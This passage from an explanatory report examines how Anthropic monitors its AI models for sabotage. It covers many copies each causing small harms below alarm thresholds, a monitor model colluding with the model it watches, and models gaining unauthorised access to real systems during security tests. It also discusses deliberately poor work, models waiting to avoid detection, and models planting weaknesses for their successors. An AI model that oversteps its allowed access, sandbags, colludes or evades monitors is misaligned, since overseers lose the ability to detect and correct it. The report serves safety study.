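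The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers had seen evidence that the public had not, so their low opinion of the monitoring deserves considerable weight.

If they are right, the low risk so far is weak evidence that the monitors work well. A model that isn't capable of causing a catastrophe would be about as safe with poor monitors as with good ones. Anthropic itself argues instead that limited ability makes the monitors effective, because a clumsy model is easy to catch. On either view, the protection would shrink as models became more capable, unless the monitors improved too.

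Testing the monitors directly would provide better evidence, but the published tests have been partial. In February, Anthropic acknowledged that it had tested its automatic monitors but not the whole process. In April, it corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview to clarify that testers had attacked one key component of a monitoring system, not the full system.

### Many copies of one offender

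A human offender can be in only one place, but a company may run thousands of copies of a model at once. If each copy stays below the alarm threshold, the small harms can add up, as they did with the hundred clerks. Suppose 10,000 copies each waste one minute of a researcher's time a day. Nobody would notice a lost minute, but together the copies would waste about 167 hours a day, the work of about 21 people.

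A stateless test would miss this, as it did at Yale. A stateful test could add up the losses, but it requires an estimate of how good the work should have been, which is much harder to predict than the level of a water tank. Anthropic was not confident that it could detect deliberately poor work by comparing a model's performance across research areas, because the areas differ so much in difficulty.

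Running many copies of a model also gives the defender an advantage, because the copies share the same weights and clear sabotage by one is evidence about all of them. Suppose each of 10,000 copies makes one attempt, and each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an unmistakable alarm. The defender should then expect about ten alarms, and the chance of none is less than one in 20,000. Those alarms might come too late if the first successful attempt did irreversible damage, and there would be no alarms if the copies did only trivial harm, such as wasting a minute.

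A plan that requires copies of a model to cooperate is easier to notice. Anthropic considered a case in which one copy develops a bad goal because of something unusual it read. To involve other copies, it would have to spread the goal or a detailed plan through code, messages or other plain text. If a large piece of this text reached hundreds of copies over a few days, at least one human operator would probably come across it. Most routes to catastrophe would probably take at least a few days to become irreversible, so staff would likely have time to stop the spread.

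This argument covers a goal that starts in one copy. If training had given every copy the same bad goal, each copy could do slightly poor work without communicating with the others. Anthropic said its argument from safeguards did not directly address simple misbehaviour spread over many occasions. For that, it relied mainly on evidence that the model had no such goal.

The monitor may also be closely related to the model it watches, and a misaligned monitor might overlook that model's misbehaviour. For example, a version of Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the coding sessions of Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran a few small tests that gave Opus 4.6 the chance to overlook misbehaviour by another copy of itself, and saw nothing concerning. Staff also spent tens of hours checking the judgments of AI graders in the most important settings and found few important misses. These checks make collusion less likely,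 but the small tests were not fully independent because Opus 4.5 graded most of them.

### Harm before anyone looks

An AI agent can take many actions in the time a person needs to read about one. Anthropic reviewed coding sessions after the fact, so its review could limit later damage but not prevent the first harmful act. That may be enough to stop a plan that takes weeks. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that extending automated monitoring to most internal use, and allowing it to interrupt the model in rare cases, could cut the risk by more than a factor of ten.

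Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, show that a model can harm outsiders during a single task. The testers gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network. They deliberately gave it internet access and switched off the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. Because the safeguards were off, the result does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

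Another group of incidents shows that detection can take months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed the fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic did not find until August.

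Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Monitoring after the fact can cover a huge amount of activity, but in this case it took about seven months to find the incidents. The models thought they were in a simulation, so they presumably had no reason to hide what they were doing. Mowshowitz took the delay as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model.

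### Ability that grows between versions

AI models have become far more capable within a year, which rarely happens with a person who steals from an employer. In mid-2025 Opus 4 often made errors on tasks longer than tens of minutes. By February 2026 Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a specialist hours. In June METR reported that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, work that would take people weeks. This undermines the argument that a model would make obvious mistakes in any long plan, but it doesn't show that an agent could carry out weeks of sabotage unnoticed, because the tasks had clear goals and required no secrecy.

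Anthropic's own ratings changed in the same direction. In its October report, it rated monitoring as strong reassurance against a model's escape, and the model's limited ability to run itself afterwards as moderate reassurance. In its February report, it lowered these ratings to moderate and weak. In October it had also counted limited ability as a moderate reason not to worry about an unsupervised copy inside the company, but it left that reason out in February.

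METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but could not make those deployments very hard to shut down.

Past experience also becomes a weaker guide as models improve. Anthropic based part of its case for Opus 4 on the good behaviour of earlier, similar models, and said that a large jump in training could invalidate that argument. Mowshowitz judged the later step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview to be equal to several ordinary releases. In August 2026 Anthropic listed possible sudden changes in ability or behaviour among the limitations of its assessment. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed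 its early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

A stronger model might also have to give up less harm to evade a monitor. The jailbreak tax fell as Claude models improved because the better models could handle the extra work, and stronger models may also be better at handling the work of avoiding a monitor. Nobody has shown this for sabotage, and monitors also improve when developers build them from newer models. But a developer can't assume that a monitor that made one model give up most of the harm it could do will restrain the next model as much.

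A misaligned model might also respond to monitoring by waiting. Anthropic considered a model that decides it must not get caught, and so does nothing harmful or acts only in ways that go unnoticed for many months. The monitor would then prevent harm for as long as the model waited, but the company might respond to the good record by giving the model more access and less supervision. A model could also prepare for its successors by planting weaknesses in code or corrupting their training data. Anthropic thought current models were very unlikely to follow such a strategy without earlier failures giving some warning. In 2025, METR had been less willing to dismiss the related possibility that a misaligned model might hide its abilities while it waited for a more powerful version or a better opportunity.
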